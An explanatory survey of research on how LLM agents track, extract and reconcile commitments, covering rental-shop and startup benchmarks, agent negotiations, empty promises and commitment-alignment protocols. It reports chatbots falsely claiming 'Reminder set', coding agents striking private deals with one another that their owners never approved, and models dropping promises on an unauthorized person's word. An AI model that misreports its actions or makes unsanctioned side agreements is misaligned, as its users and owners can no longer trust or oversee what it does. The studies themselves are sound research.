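*OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong et al., 2026) has LLM agents manage a simulated Beijing shop that rents out tents, sleeping bags and other outdoor equipment. The shop starts with 27 items and 3,000 yuan. Over 200 days it receives about 1,100 booking requests, and walk-in customers rent from the same stock. The agent sets prices, accepts or declines bookings, buys and sells equipment, and limits how many items walk-in customers can take. Each day starts a new session, so the agent loses its earlier reasoning, but it can look up every booking and its own notes.

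A confirmed booking commits the shop to particular products on particular dates. The software confirms it without checking whether the shop will have the equipment. The agent's instructions include a warning about this and a rule that returned equipment needs cleaning and cannot go out again the same day. If the shop fails to supply a booking, it pays the customer compensation, which rises from 25% of the first day's price with a week's notice to 100% on the day.

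Seven models each ran the shop once in each of two simulated worlds, which had different random events. Huang and colleagues also ran a fixed set of rules called Calendar, which accepts a booking only if the rent should exceed the cleaning cost and the booking creates no projected shortage. Calendar therefore makes an admission check, while the models had to decide for themselves whether to make one. The results, averaged over the two worlds, were:

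| Manager | Confirmations that left an earlier booking short | Bookings delivered | Reliability | Value gained (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 1.6% | 253.5 | 95.9% | 2,557 |
| GPT 6 Luna | 4.7% | 206.5 | 93.8% | 947 |
| Calendar (fixed rules) | not measured | 156.5 | 91.7% | 1,120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2% | 296.5 | 90.7% | 636 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 13.9% | 263.0 | 84.6% | 736 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.5% | 238.5 | 80.7% | 155 |
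| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.6% | 294.5 | 79.1% | −573 |
| GLM 5.2 | 16.6% | 243.5 | 72.6% | −231 |

Reliability is the number of bookings delivered, divided by that number plus the number that failed through the shop's fault. To get the first column of percentages, Huang and colleagues replayed each run and compared projected supply just before and after each confirmation. Among confirmations that affected a product an earlier booking also needed, they counted those that left an earlier booking short that had been covered before.

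Sol, Luna and Opus created a new shortage in roughly 2 to 5% of these confirmations, and the other four models in 14 to 20%. The two groups' rates don't overlap in any world, although some of the counts are small. Luna's highest rate, 7.5%, comes from 3 of 40 confirmations. The difference is less clear for offers with fixed terms, which the agent could only accept or decline. For these, Opus created a shortage 6.8% of the time and MiMo 7.9%.

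A projected shortage doesn't prove that the agent failed to notice a conflict, since the agent might accept a booking for a tent and plan to buy another the next day. But many shortages remained when there was little time left to fix them. The four less reliable models had a projected shortage in 27 to 43% of daily checks of bookings due within one or two days, compared with 8 to 10% for the other three.

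Calendar's 91.7% also shows that an admission check can't prevent every failure, because customers return equipment late or damage it after the shop has accepted other bookings. The result doesn't isolate the check's effect, since Calendar also used fixed prices and a fixed selection of twelve products. Sol delivered more bookings than Calendar, and more reliably, so a language model can manage its commitments well without a built-in check. However, four of the seven models were clearly less reliable than a simple set of rules.

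### Knowing a rule and forgetting to use it

Many of the conflicts were indirect, because they depended on the time it takes to clean returned equipment. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by checking each day's new bookings against the shop's planned stock, with and without a day for cleaning. In one world, 90% of DeepSeek's new bookings fitted if equipment could go out again on the day it came back, but only 68% fitted with the cleaning day. About two-thirds of the bookings that failed with the cleaning day would therefore have fitted without it.

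In earlier sections, a checker missed an indirect conflict because it lacked a domain rule. DeepSeek had the rule but applied it inconsistently. By day 39 it had written the cleaning rule in its notes and cancelled two bookings because of it, but on days 144 and 145 it planned to reuse sleeping pads on the day they came back.

DeepSeek made a stranger mistake with a booking for three chairs, due for pickup on day 180. On day 178 it reviewed the booking and correctly worked out that only one chair would be ready, because the other two were due back on day 180 and would still need cleaning. But it then saw that the shop had already confirmed the booking, and concluded that same-day reuse must be allowed. It wrote this conclusion in its notes for the next day. The two chairs came back on time but weren't clean until day 181, so they missed the pickup and the shop paid 16 yuan in compensation.

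DeepSeek treated its own promise as evidence that it could keep the promise. The same mistake can happen whenever a system records commitments without checking them, because "confirmed" can mean either that the parties have agreed or that someone has verified the supply. A booking system could reduce the risk by showing the two facts separately, for example as "agreed with customer" and "equipment available".

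### One lantern, two customers

Even Sol, the best of the seven models, accepted two incompatible bookings. The shop had one long-lasting lantern. On day 78 Sol promised it to a customer for days 90 to 92. On day 82 another customer requested it for days 89 to 92. Sol looked up the first booking, described the new one as feasible, and accepted it.

Sol noticed the double booking on day 88 and tried unsuccessfully to renegotiate with the first customer. The second customer collected the lantern on day 89. The shop cancelled the first booking on day 90 and paid 40.50 yuan.

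Both customers needed the lantern throughout their rental periods, so Günay and Yolum's timing rule for such promises would have detected the overlap on day 82. Cleaning and late returns played no part in the conflict. Declining the second booking that day would have cost the shop only the rent. If the shop had cancelled the first booking by day 83, it would have owed about 10 yuan in compensation under the benchmark's formula. By day 88, when Sol noticed the problem, cancelling would have cost about 32 yuan.

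Sol apparently hadn't decided to sacrifice the first customer, since it described the new booking as feasible. It had also looked up the right record, so better access to its own commitments would not have helped. It needed to compare two sets of dates, which a few lines of ordinary code can do without error.

Opus had a different problem. It could interpret the cleaning queue but did not check the result against all the bookings it affected. On day 129, it checked the queue while dealing with a chair shortage expected on day 133. The queue also showed that some sleeping bags and pads would be ready on day 131, one day too late for another booking. Opus kept working on the chairs and left that booking unchanged, and the shop had to cancel it the next day. Five days earlier, Opus had used the same kind of check correctly to keep a booking for a table and chairs.

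### Once the conflict is in view

The same models could reason well about a conflict once they had identified it. On day 184, six days after its mistake with the chairs, DeepSeek found that two bookings for the next day together needed one more sleeping bag and one more pad than the shop would have. One booking was worth 73.50 yuan and the other 13.20. DeepSeek compared the rents, the cancellation charges and the time each booking would occupy the equipment, and considered that waiting until pickup would raise the compensation. It cancelled the smaller booking a day early for 7.86 yuan and delivered the larger one.

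Opus made a similar comparison when a 29-yuan booking needed a tent that another booking was using. The customer had refused to change the dates, and a second tent would cost 89.61 yuan. Opus considered what it could earn by renting out the new tent later or recover by selling it, then cancelled the booking for 5.18 yuan.

Noticing a conflict is harder than weighing two bookings against each other, partly because the agent gets no signal to check for one. Every new booking, walk-in rental or sale of equipment could affect any earlier promise, so the agent has to check even when everything seems fine. When it is weighing two bookings, it already knows which ones to compare.

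Older models show a similar gap between finding a conflict on request and mentioning one unprompted. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with contradictory instructions, such as to write an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When asked whether the instructions conflicted, GPT-4o scored 84.9% on F1, which combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. When just given a task with one or two conflicts, it wrote the text without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% when asked, and mentioned the conflict unprompted in 45% of cases.

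A model that doesn't mention a contradiction may still have noticed it and chosen one instruction. The experiment also tested instructions in a single prompt, which are easier to compare than promises made days apart. Still, it suggests that engineers should require an explicit check for conflicts before each new promise. The lantern case is a reason to have ordinary code make that check where possible, since Sol had the earlier booking in its context and still got the answer wrong.

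### When the stakes have no price

The evidence that models weigh conflicts well is weaker than the evidence that they miss them. Huang and colleagues describe a few good decisions but do not count how often the models chose well. The bookings were also easy to compare because the rents and cancellation charges were available in yuan.

*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conflicts without prices. It used calendars created for ten fictional people, such as a chief executive or a doctoral student. The model had to accept one event from each group of overlapping events and decline the rest. It had to infer each person's priorities, such as putting deadlines first, from an organization chart and earlier decisions.

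With five overlapping events, choosing at random would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 was wrong in 35% of 104 decisions. It also learned little over the year, since its error rate fell by only about 9% between the first and last quarters. Newer models may do better, but they would lack the same information. The hotel's agent could see that Alder and Birch both want its rooms and still not know that the manager would rather disappoint Birch. It should then ask the manager, which it can do only if it notices the conflict in time.

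### What one shop can't show

In OutfitterBench, each model ran the shop only twice, and its two results can differ a lot. DeepSeek's reliability was 74.6% in one world and 83.7% in the other, a larger gap than the one between its average and Kimi's. The difference between the two groups of models is therefore more trustworthy than the order within each group.

The shop also has a single manager, and its customers follow fixed rules, unlike LLM agents, which might make vague promises, misremember what was agreed or bluff about having another offer. All the bookings are structured records with exact products and dates. The hotel's agent would have to find its promises in ordinary messages, so it could miss conflicts for reasons this benchmark doesn't test.

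Huang and colleagues did not test the models with an automatic capacity check, although they recommend testing such support. That experiment would show how many of the failures a check could prevent. It might also show that a strict check turns away bookings that a good manager would accept and then buy equipment to cover.

### Taking on too much work

Agents can also overcommit when no two promises conflict. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), twelve models each ran a simulated startup for a year, three times. The startup has eight employees and earns money by completing contracts before their deadlines. An employee who works on several contracts at once divides their time equally among them. The agent can look up how much work each contract requires and how fast each employee works, so it can calculate whether they will finish in time. However, about a third of the clients secretly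 increase the work after the agent accepts a contract.

Accepting dishonest clients' contracts was the most common cause of missed deadlines. But seven of the eleven models in the failure analysis also missed a substantial share because they assigned employees who were too slow or were working on too many contracts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overcommitted the most. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote two sensible rules in its notes: the work required, divided by the employees' total speed, had to be less than the hours left before the deadline, and the company should take one contract at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. It averaged 7.2 open contracts at once over the whole run, while the other models averaged between 1.0 and 2.5 across their three runs.

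Sonnet needed both rules. Suppose the eight employees together complete 40 units of work an hour, and four contracts each require 1,200 units within 60 hours. Each contract takes 30 hours, so each passes the first rule on its own. But the company can complete only two in time, so any three form a group conflict. Taking one contract at a time would have prevented this conflict, but Sonnet abandoned that rule one turn later.

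Sonnet broke its own rule partly because its instructions were to run several tasks at once when possible. Kimi K2.5 avoided the problem even though it never inspected a contract before accepting it. It had only 1.3 contracts open on average, and it finished fourth of the twelve. An agent that keeps more capacity spare has fewer conflicts to find, although it may earn less.

### Agreements among agents

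The agents in these experiments made promises to simulated customers, while the LLM agents in Kumar, Abebe and colleagues' (2026) *SCARCE* made agreements with one another. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a different program before a private deadline, but they shared one machine for running commands. They bid for time on it, exchanged private messages and voted on the order. No agent could reserve more than five minutes at once.

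Agents running on the newer models began to trade favours, for example by letting another agent go first in return for support the next time their bids were equal. Such exchanges appeared in 13 to 21% of negotiation rounds with Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.2, and in at most 4% with the four other models. With GLM 5.3, they disappeared when agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Agents sometimes kept these agreements even when doing so gave them a worse place in the queue, but the agreements became rarer later in a run as bids rose.

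Kumar and colleagues did not measure how often the agreements conflicted, but one of their transcripts shows a dispute over an agreed rule. A group of Kimi K3 agents had settled on an order for breaking ties between equal bids. The shorter job went first, and the agents compared deadlines only if the jobs were equally long. In round 31 two agents tied:

| Agent | Time needed | Time left before its deadline |
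|---|---|---|
| A | 150 seconds | about 152 seconds |
| B | 120 seconds | about 225 seconds |

Under the rule, B went first and left A with 32 seconds, too little to be useful. If A went first, it could finish, and B would still get 75 seconds. A pointed this out and argued that the group had agreed to the rule when the shorter job also had the tighter deadline. B replied that A had once won a tie under the same rule and B had accepted the result.

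The rule was consistent, because it stated which criterion came first. But A did the arithmetic correctly and noticed that the rule no longer served its purpose. A had a strong reason to notice, since it was about to lose its turn. An agent that benefits from a conflict, or doesn't expect to suffer from it, may look for it less carefully.

Deals with other agents can also conflict with an agent's duty to its owner. In one run, a GLM 5.2 agent that had spent more than 1,000 seconds waiting complained to another that deals to take turns, along with late places in the queue, had ruined both their deadlines. The deals may not have been the main cause, because the tasks were so hard that no model completed one in the first round. But the agents' owners had not approved the deals and might not have known about them.

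A check for conflicting commitments would have to cover both what an agent owes its owner and what it has promised other agents in private messages. Those messages are often vaguely worded. One GLM 5.3 agent, for example, promised that in later rounds it would "weigh actual need and stated price together". A program would have to work out what that commits the agent to do before it could check for conflicts.

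## Turning conversation into commitments that can be checked

A conflict checker compares records, but LLM agents make promises in ordinary sentences. Suppose an LLM agent handles the bookings for Charlie's only car, Herbie. The agent has promised Herbie to Linus for all of this week, but then it writes to Sally, "I'll have it ready by Friday if you confirm." To find the conflict, a program first has to turn this sentence into a record like C(Charlie, Sally, Sally confirms, Herbie is ready for Sally by Friday).

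Every part of that record takes some interpretation. "I" is the agent, but Charlie owes the car. "It" refers to something in an earlier message. "Ready" could mean clean and parked at the office, or waiting outside Sally's house. A mistake in any part can hide a conflict or cause a false alarm:

| Part of the record | The program misses a conflict if it | The program raises a false alarm if it |
|---|---|---|
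| Whether it is a promise | takes the sentence for small talk and records nothing | records "I could have it ready by Friday" as a promise |
| Debtor | files the promise under another rental firm in the same conversation | files that other firm's promise under Charlie |
| Creditor | files the promise under Linus, and deletes it when Linus cancels | counts Sally and her assistant as two customers who each want Herbie |
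| Condition | adds "if Linus cancels", so that the two promises never fall due together | drops "if you confirm" and reports a definite conflict, although Sally may never confirm |
| Content | takes "it" to be the roof rack Sally also asked about | takes "it" to be Herbie when the agent meant the roof rack |
| Deadline | takes "Friday" to be next week's | takes "Friday" to be this week's when the agent meant next week's |

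Models make similar mistakes even with contracts, which are carefully worded. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), an audit of models that extract terms from contracts, bases its checking questions on the most common failure for each kind of term. For example, the questions check whether the model changed "may" to "shall", left out a trigger condition or an exception, guessed a date from the context, or treated 30 days as one month.

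### Finding the promises

People don't always agree on what counts as a promise. For *Smart To-Do* (2020), a system that turns emails into to-do items, three judges marked the sentences where the sender committed to doing something. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.694, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on their majority votes found 84% of the commitments, and 86% of the sentences it flagged were commitments.

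*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to extract promises from chatbot replies. The extraction rules exclude statements of ability ("I can set reminders"), polite closings, and promises in emails that the chatbot drafts for the user to send. Human annotators found a commitment in 94% of the replies the model flagged, but the model flagged only 69% of the replies in which the annotators found one.

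Missed promises are especially harmful to a conflict checker because it needs every promise in a conflict to detect it. If a program finds each promise with a probability of 0.69, independently of the others, it finds both promises in a conflicting pair 48% of the time and all three promises in a three-way conflict only 33% of the time. A solver can't make up for promises the program misses, though business messages may be easier to read than chatbot replies.

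### Promises an agent has no means to keep

Tang and colleagues built their extractor to study empty commitments, which are promises of later action that nothing in the agent's software can carry out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user sends a message cannot keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow". A program that only compares commitments with one another would accept this promise if it didn't conflict with any other commitment.

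The experiment used 293 requests for later action, such as reminders, callbacks and alerts. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered each request in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had only basic ones, such as a clock. Of the other three, one added a scheduler, one added a memory that lasts between conversations, and one added a way to pass requests to human staff.

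With no tools and no information about when they would run again, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of all replies and falsely claimed to have done something, as in "Reminder set", in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies, but it also judged them itself.

The 45.9% figure is probably too high, because the judge sometimes flagged replies that the human annotators considered honest. Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5% or more after allowing for this. They also wrote more than half of the requests from templates. The failure rate was 26.2% for requests from a collection of real voice-assistant commands.

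A scheduler reduced the failure rate to 14.8%, but the models didn't always use it. Of the promises that required a call to the scheduler, 7.6% came without one, even after Tang and colleagues excluded replies that were mainly asking for details. They tried three remedies, with these changes in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
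|---|---|---|---|
| State in the prompt what the software can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct the model to call the tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The rewriting step removes the promise without scheduling anything, so the user knows to set an alarm. A conflict checker could apply the same test before it compares promises, since fixed rules can settle most cases from the agent's list of tools.

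### Who can cancel a promise

The program also has to update its record when someone cancels a promise. If it misses a cancellation, it will report conflicts with a promise that no longer exists. If it accepts a cancellation from the wrong person, it will delete a promise that still holds, and the agent may then promise the same car to someone else.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated workplace chat. An assistant promises a colleague, Alice, to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Someone later tells the assistant to cancel. Only Alice, a person she has named, or a person authorized by company policy can release it from the promise. The 1,440 episodes differ in who cancels, how they word it, how long the assistant must remember the promise, and whether its instructions include a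 policy on who may cancel.

Among six models, the smaller ones tended to carry out promises even after a valid release, while the larger ones tended to make the opposite mistake and accept a cancellation from anyone. Without the policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out released promises in 67% of cases, often after replying that it understood the cancellation. When a colleague with no right to cancel a promise did so directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%.

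Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger, in which the model itself recorded each promise and any change in its status. The software showed the model its ledger after every message:

| Model | Carried out released promises, without → with ledger | Recorded an invalid cancellation, ledger alone → with policy | Handled correctly, policy alone → policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 67% → 46% | 44% → 48% |
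| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 77% → 1% | 63% → 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% → 4% | 84% → 14% | 59% → 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 24% | 85% → 68% | 35% → 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 0% | 42% → 0% | 49% → 83% |

The ledger nearly stopped Qwen3.5-9B from acting on released promises, but without the policy, the model also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, and then acted on them. Its rate of dropping promises on the wrong person's word rose from 9% to 67%, not counting promises it would have forgotten anyway. The policy largely fixed this for Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Luna, but Qwen3.5-9B and Llama still recorded many invalid cancellations.

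The ledger's contents also matter. In another test, Wei and colleagues gave Gemma an accurate list of open promises and their creditors, but did not update it after a release. Gemma then carried out released promises in 74% of cases, compared with 53% when it had no list. When the list also recorded releases, the rate fell to 32%. A useful record therefore needs the current status of each promise and the name of whoever changed it. Each episode contained only one such promise, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would maintain a ledger of fifty.

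### Comparing promises without a formal record

An engineer could skip the formal record and ask a language model to look for contradictions in the text itself. ConInstruct, the test of contradictory writing instructions from the previous section, suggests that this works best when the contradiction is plain. ConInstruct created 864 tasks with a single conflict by adding contradictory requirements, one at a time, to 100 writing tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average F1 score, 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both requirements were of the same kind, such as two limits on length, but 74.6% when they were of different kinds, such as a required phrase and a rule about tone.

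Human annotators had also rewritten any conflict that was open to interpretation, such as "must be brief" alongside a limit of 150 to 200 words, but promises in real messages aren't rewritten this way.

Models often don't report a conflict unless asked, so He and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to look for conflicts and ask the user about them. With this prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96% of the tasks with one conflict, but also in 40% of the tasks with none. At those rates, if 5 promises in 100 conflicted, the model would give about 5 correct warnings and 38 false ones.

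Newer open-weight models also rarely point out conflicts between instructions. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 of them incompatible instructions from sources such as the operator, the user and a saved note. A keyword search found that models flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. They followed the first instruction in 72 to 95% of these replies when both were in the same message, but in only 23 to 63% when they were in separate messages. An agent's choice between two promises may therefore depend on where they appear in its context rather than on which matters more.

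A model can also translate the text into logic so that a solver can compare the results. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on confidentiality agreements. The solver checked whether a clause implied a statement, contradicted it or did neither. Translations by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to the right answer 74.5% of the time. The other four models scored between 42% and 60%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%.

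Many errors came from assumptions the text leaves unstated. Suppose a clause allows the use of information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. To conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, the solver must also be given the assumption that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Without that assumption, the solver finds neither an implication nor a contradiction. Likewise, when a conflict checker finds no contradiction, the promises may be compatible, or the translation may have left out a fact.

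### Duties nobody put into words

A program that extracts only explicit promises would miss duties that never appear in any message. In the rental shop that Huang and colleagues simulated, for example, no customer had asked for the cleaning day that caused many of the shortages.

In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, ObligationBench, to test whether models can find unstated duties. It contains 240 records of coding agents at work, half of which end with at least one necessary safety step undone. The model under test reads the task and the whole record, then lists what is still missing. In one of their cases, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website but did not add a check that rejects expired logins, so an old login would keep working.

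Among 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the most missing steps, at 49.0%. No model gave a complete and correct list in more than 10% of the cases with missing steps. The three guard models, trained to recognize unsafe content or actions, found at most 5.6% of the missing steps. A forbidden action is easier to recognize than a missing step because it appears in the record.

Missing steps were harder to find when the duty to take them had arisen long before the end or when there were several of them. Across five models, the average share found fell from 42.8% when the earliest duty arose within the last four actions to 25.5% when more than sixteen actions had followed it, and from 58.3% with one missing step to 23.6% with five. These results are a reason to record a duty when it arises instead of searching the history for it later.

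Feng and colleagues improved detection by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 40,000 synthetic examples, after which it found 57.5% of the missing steps. When it advised a coding agent that was about to finish, the share of tasks with both working and safe code rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. But deciding which steps are missing is partly a matter of judgement, since the two engineers who reviewed the benchmark initially agreed on the full list in only 82.2% of cases.

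### Writing the commitment first

Agents could avoid extraction by writing their commitments in a small formal language from the start. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, tried this with pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft. Each agent knew something about the task that the other didn't. Suppose one agent, the supplier, has wooden planks, and another, the crafter, can make a table from them. They reach a commitment like this:

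1. **Proposal.** The supplier's model writes two lines. The first lists its own steps, which are to get eight planks and deliver them. The second lists the steps it requests from the crafter, here to make one table.
2. **Format check.** A program rejects the proposal if it contains an unknown skill, a duplicate field or an invalid quantity.
3. **Answer.** The crafter writes down its own steps. The program replaces variants such as "count" and "quantity" with a single form, and then checks that the steps match the request.
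4. **Compatibility check.** The program checks that both sides agree on the handover, including the item, the quantity, the place, and who gives what to whom.
5. **Test for cycles.** The program combines both lists into one graph of which step must come before which, and rejects the plan if the graph contains a circle.
6. **Commitment.** If the plan passes, the supplier owes the planks at once, and the crafter owes the table once it has the planks.

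In the notation used so far, the result is C(supplier, crafter, true, planks received) and C(crafter, supplier, planks received, table finished). The test for cycles would also reject the deadlocked bicycle sale, so the buyer and seller would have to agree on a different sequence before either was committed.

A small model trained on this language completed all 128 test tasks and took a median of 2.3 seconds to reach a commitment. Models trained to use ordinary conversation also completed every task, but took a median of 7.1 seconds. The difference came from the short messages rather than the formal structure, since a version with the same fields but longer labels also took 7.1 seconds. A firm that only wants checkable records could therefore use a more readable format if it can accept a delay of a few seconds.

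Agents can still formally commit to the wrong assignment. In a further test, the models chose the assignment from a written description. Of the 2,198 tasks that failed after the agents had committed, 2,181 failed because the agents correctly carried out the wrong assignment. The language removes the need to interpret messages between agents, but someone still has to interpret what the customer wants.

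The language is also narrow. It has eight skills, such as "deliver" and "craft", and each agent's part can have at most five steps. Its fields cover items, quantities and places but not deadlines, so Charlie's agent couldn't write "by Friday" in it. An engineer could easily add a deadline field, but "a comparable room if yours isn't available" or "we'll do our best" would be harder to add, because the checker would need a rule for which rooms are comparable or how much effort is enough. Businesses sometimes leave such terms open on purpose because they can't settle them yet. If the language can't express them, agents may put them in a separate message that the checker never reads.

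GenCoord's checks compare only the two halves of one plan, so the plan would still pass if the supplier had already promised the same planks to a third agent. A separate step would have to check the plan against the supplier's earlier commitments before admitting it.

### Two names for one car

Two correct records can still hide a conflict if they use different names for the same thing. Suppose Charlie's agent records that Sally gets "Herbie" on Friday and that Linus gets "the white Beetle" on Friday. Both records match what the customers were told, but they describe the same car. The program applies the rule that one car can't be with two customers only when the names match, so it finds no conflict. A better solver wouldn't help, because nothing in the records shows that the two names refer to one car. Using the same name for different things causes false alarms, for instance if two branches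 of a rental firm each have a vehicle called "the van".

Standard message formats don't ensure that agents mean the same thing by the same words. FIPA-ACL, an older language for messages between agents, had a field for naming the vocabulary in use, but according to *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), that field was only a label, and nothing reconciled different vocabularies. The newer protocols A2A and MCP standardize the form of a message, but two agents can exchange a correctly formatted booking request and still mean different things by "New York".

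Programs can match names that differ only in form. *FOL-Proof* (2026), a system that checks translations from text into logic, links "saw" to "see" but doesn't try to match synonyms in general. Language models can match synonyms, but not reliably. In the experiments for *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025), models had trouble treating "lessThan" and "less than" as the same name even when told to. *PolicyKG* (2026), which turns an institution's policies into formal rules, maps the model's own terms to a fixed vocabulary. This would work for Charlie if he first listed his cars and their nicknames.

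Agents from different firms may also use the same word differently. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each word before relying on it. Both agents say whether the word applies to each of a series of shared examples, and they keep the word only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that they contradict each other in at most 5% of cases.

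In simulations with six colour words where one agent used some words differently, the method reduced disagreement from 7.4% to 2.1%, but only 2.6 words remained on average. Even two agents with identical definitions kept only 3.8 words, because of random errors and small samples. With fine-tuned language models that moderated online content, the method cut disagreement by 51%. It also assumes that the agents answer honestly, but a firm might prefer to keep a term such as "comparable room" vague.

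This test can reveal that two agents mean different things by "ready", but not that "Herbie" and "the white Beetle" are the same car. For physical things, a simpler remedy is to have the agent choose an identifier from the inventory, such as a registration number, instead of writing a name. This works within one firm, but if a hotel and a travel agency number the same rooms differently, someone has to maintain a table linking the two sets of numbers.

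## When the parties disagree about which commitments hold

A debtor and a creditor can use the same names and read every message correctly but have different records of what the debtor owes. Each works out the commitments from the messages it has sent and received, and messages take time to arrive. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, assume only that the network doesn't invent or corrupt messages, so it may lose them or deliver them out of order.

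Protocols for today's AI agents have the same problem. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) examines the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard that lets AI agents shop for their users. An agent might change an order and then send a request to complete the purchase. If the purchase request arrives first, the merchant may process the old order. The agent can prevent this by waiting for each reply before sending its next request, but the standard leaves that rule implicit.

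### A payment near the deadline

Suppose the hotel offers Alder its last 20 rooms if Alder pays by 18:00. Alder pays through a payment service, which holds the money until the hotel has provided the rooms.

| Time | Event | The hotel infers that its commitment is | Alder infers that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | The hotel sends the offer | conditional | (no commitment yet) |
| 17:31 | Alder receives the offer | conditional | conditional |
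| 17:57 | Alder pays the service and sends the hotel a notice | conditional | active |
| 18:00 | The deadline passes | expired | active |
| 18:01 | The hotel promises the rooms to Birch | expired | active |
| 18:02 | Alder's notice reaches the hotel | expired | active |

The disagreement at 17:57 would have ended if notice of the payment had reached the hotel by the 18:00 deadline. It persists after the deadline because each agent dates the payment by when it learned of it. Alder recorded the payment at 17:57, and the hotel recorded it at 18:02, two minutes late. Neither agent is lying, but the hotel may now have promised the same rooms twice.

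### Alignment, safety and liveness

Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, call agents aligned if, whenever a creditor infers a commitment, the debtor infers it too. (This has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.) If S(O) is what an agent can infer from the messages it has observed, the condition for debtor x and creditor y is:

$$C(x, y, r, u) \in S(O_y) \Rightarrow C(x, y, r, u) \in S(O_x)$$

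The condition applies in only one direction. At 17:30 only the hotel infers a commitment, which is harmless because Alder isn't expecting anything yet. At 17:57 Alder expects rooms that the hotel doesn't yet know it owes, which could leave passengers waiting in the lobby without rooms.

Chopra and Singh apply the test only when no messages are in transit and both agents have sent any notices they owe each other. Otherwise, almost every purchase would briefly count as misaligned. But a busy system may never reach that state, so in *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (2015) they test each commitment separately. A message in transit about one booking then doesn't affect the test of another.

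Alignment differs from safety and liveness, two other properties that engineers check in a protocol. A protocol is safe if agents following it can never send inconsistent information, such as two prices for one booking number. It is live if every run can be completed, so the agents never deadlock. In the purchase in the table, the messages are all consistent about the rooms and the price, and nobody is stuck, but the hotel and Alder still disagree about what the hotel owes.

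### When a cancellation crosses a payment

Cancellations can cause the same disagreement even when there is no deadline. Suppose the hotel withdraws its offer at 17:50 and Alder, which hasn't received the withdrawal, pays the hotel directly at 17:51. The hotel's record shows that it cancelled a commitment that was still conditional, which it was free to do. Alder's record shows the cancellation arriving after the payment, which would mean the hotel still owes the rooms.

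In 2009 Chopra and Singh proposed that the parties agree in advance which event takes priority. If payment takes priority, the hotel must respond to the late payment by promising the rooms again, unconditionally. If cancellation does, Alder must release the hotel from its promise when the cancellation arrives. Both rules restore alignment, but they affect conflicts differently.

Under payment priority, the hotel might promise the rooms to Birch at 17:52 and then receive Alder's payment at 17:54. It would then owe the rooms to both airlines, and it could not have detected the conflict by checking its own messages at 17:52. The hotel could avoid this by holding the rooms until Alder confirms that it has seen the cancellation. If messages arrive in the order sent, any payment Alder sent before the confirmation will also arrive before it.

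Under cancellation priority, the hotel can resell the rooms at once, but Alder may have paid for rooms it won't get. Each rule also lets one party cheat by pretending that the messages crossed. Alder could pay after reading the cancellation, or the hotel could cancel after reading the payment message. Chopra and Singh set aside trust.

The 2009 method can also undo unrelated deals, because it merges unconditional commitments between the same two agents. If Alder had also paid for a meeting room, releasing the hotel from its commitment to provide the bedrooms could release it from providing the meeting room. The 2015 version gives each transaction an identifier, and a cancellation removes all the commitments in that transaction and no others. A late message cannot restore a cancelled transaction, so messages no longer have to arrive in order.

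This simpler rule always favours the debtor. The hotel could accept Alder's money and then cancel, and the parties would still be aligned because both would agree that the hotel owes no rooms. A promise to refund the money would disappear too if it belonged to the same transaction. Alder would therefore need some other protection.

### How Tosca finds the missing messages

Sometimes a debtor never hears about an event. If the protocol for the payment service didn't include a notice to the hotel, the hotel could receive every message addressed to it and still not know that Alder had paid. *Tosca* presents a method for finding such gaps and adding the missing messages. An engineer supplies one description of the messages and another of the commitments.

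The first description uses the protocol language BSPL, which doesn't list the order of messages. Instead, it says what information each message needs and what it produces:

| Message | From → to | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | hotel → Alder | nothing | booking number, number of rooms, price |
| Payment | Alder → payment service | booking number | payment number |
| Keys | hotel → Alder | booking number | room numbers |

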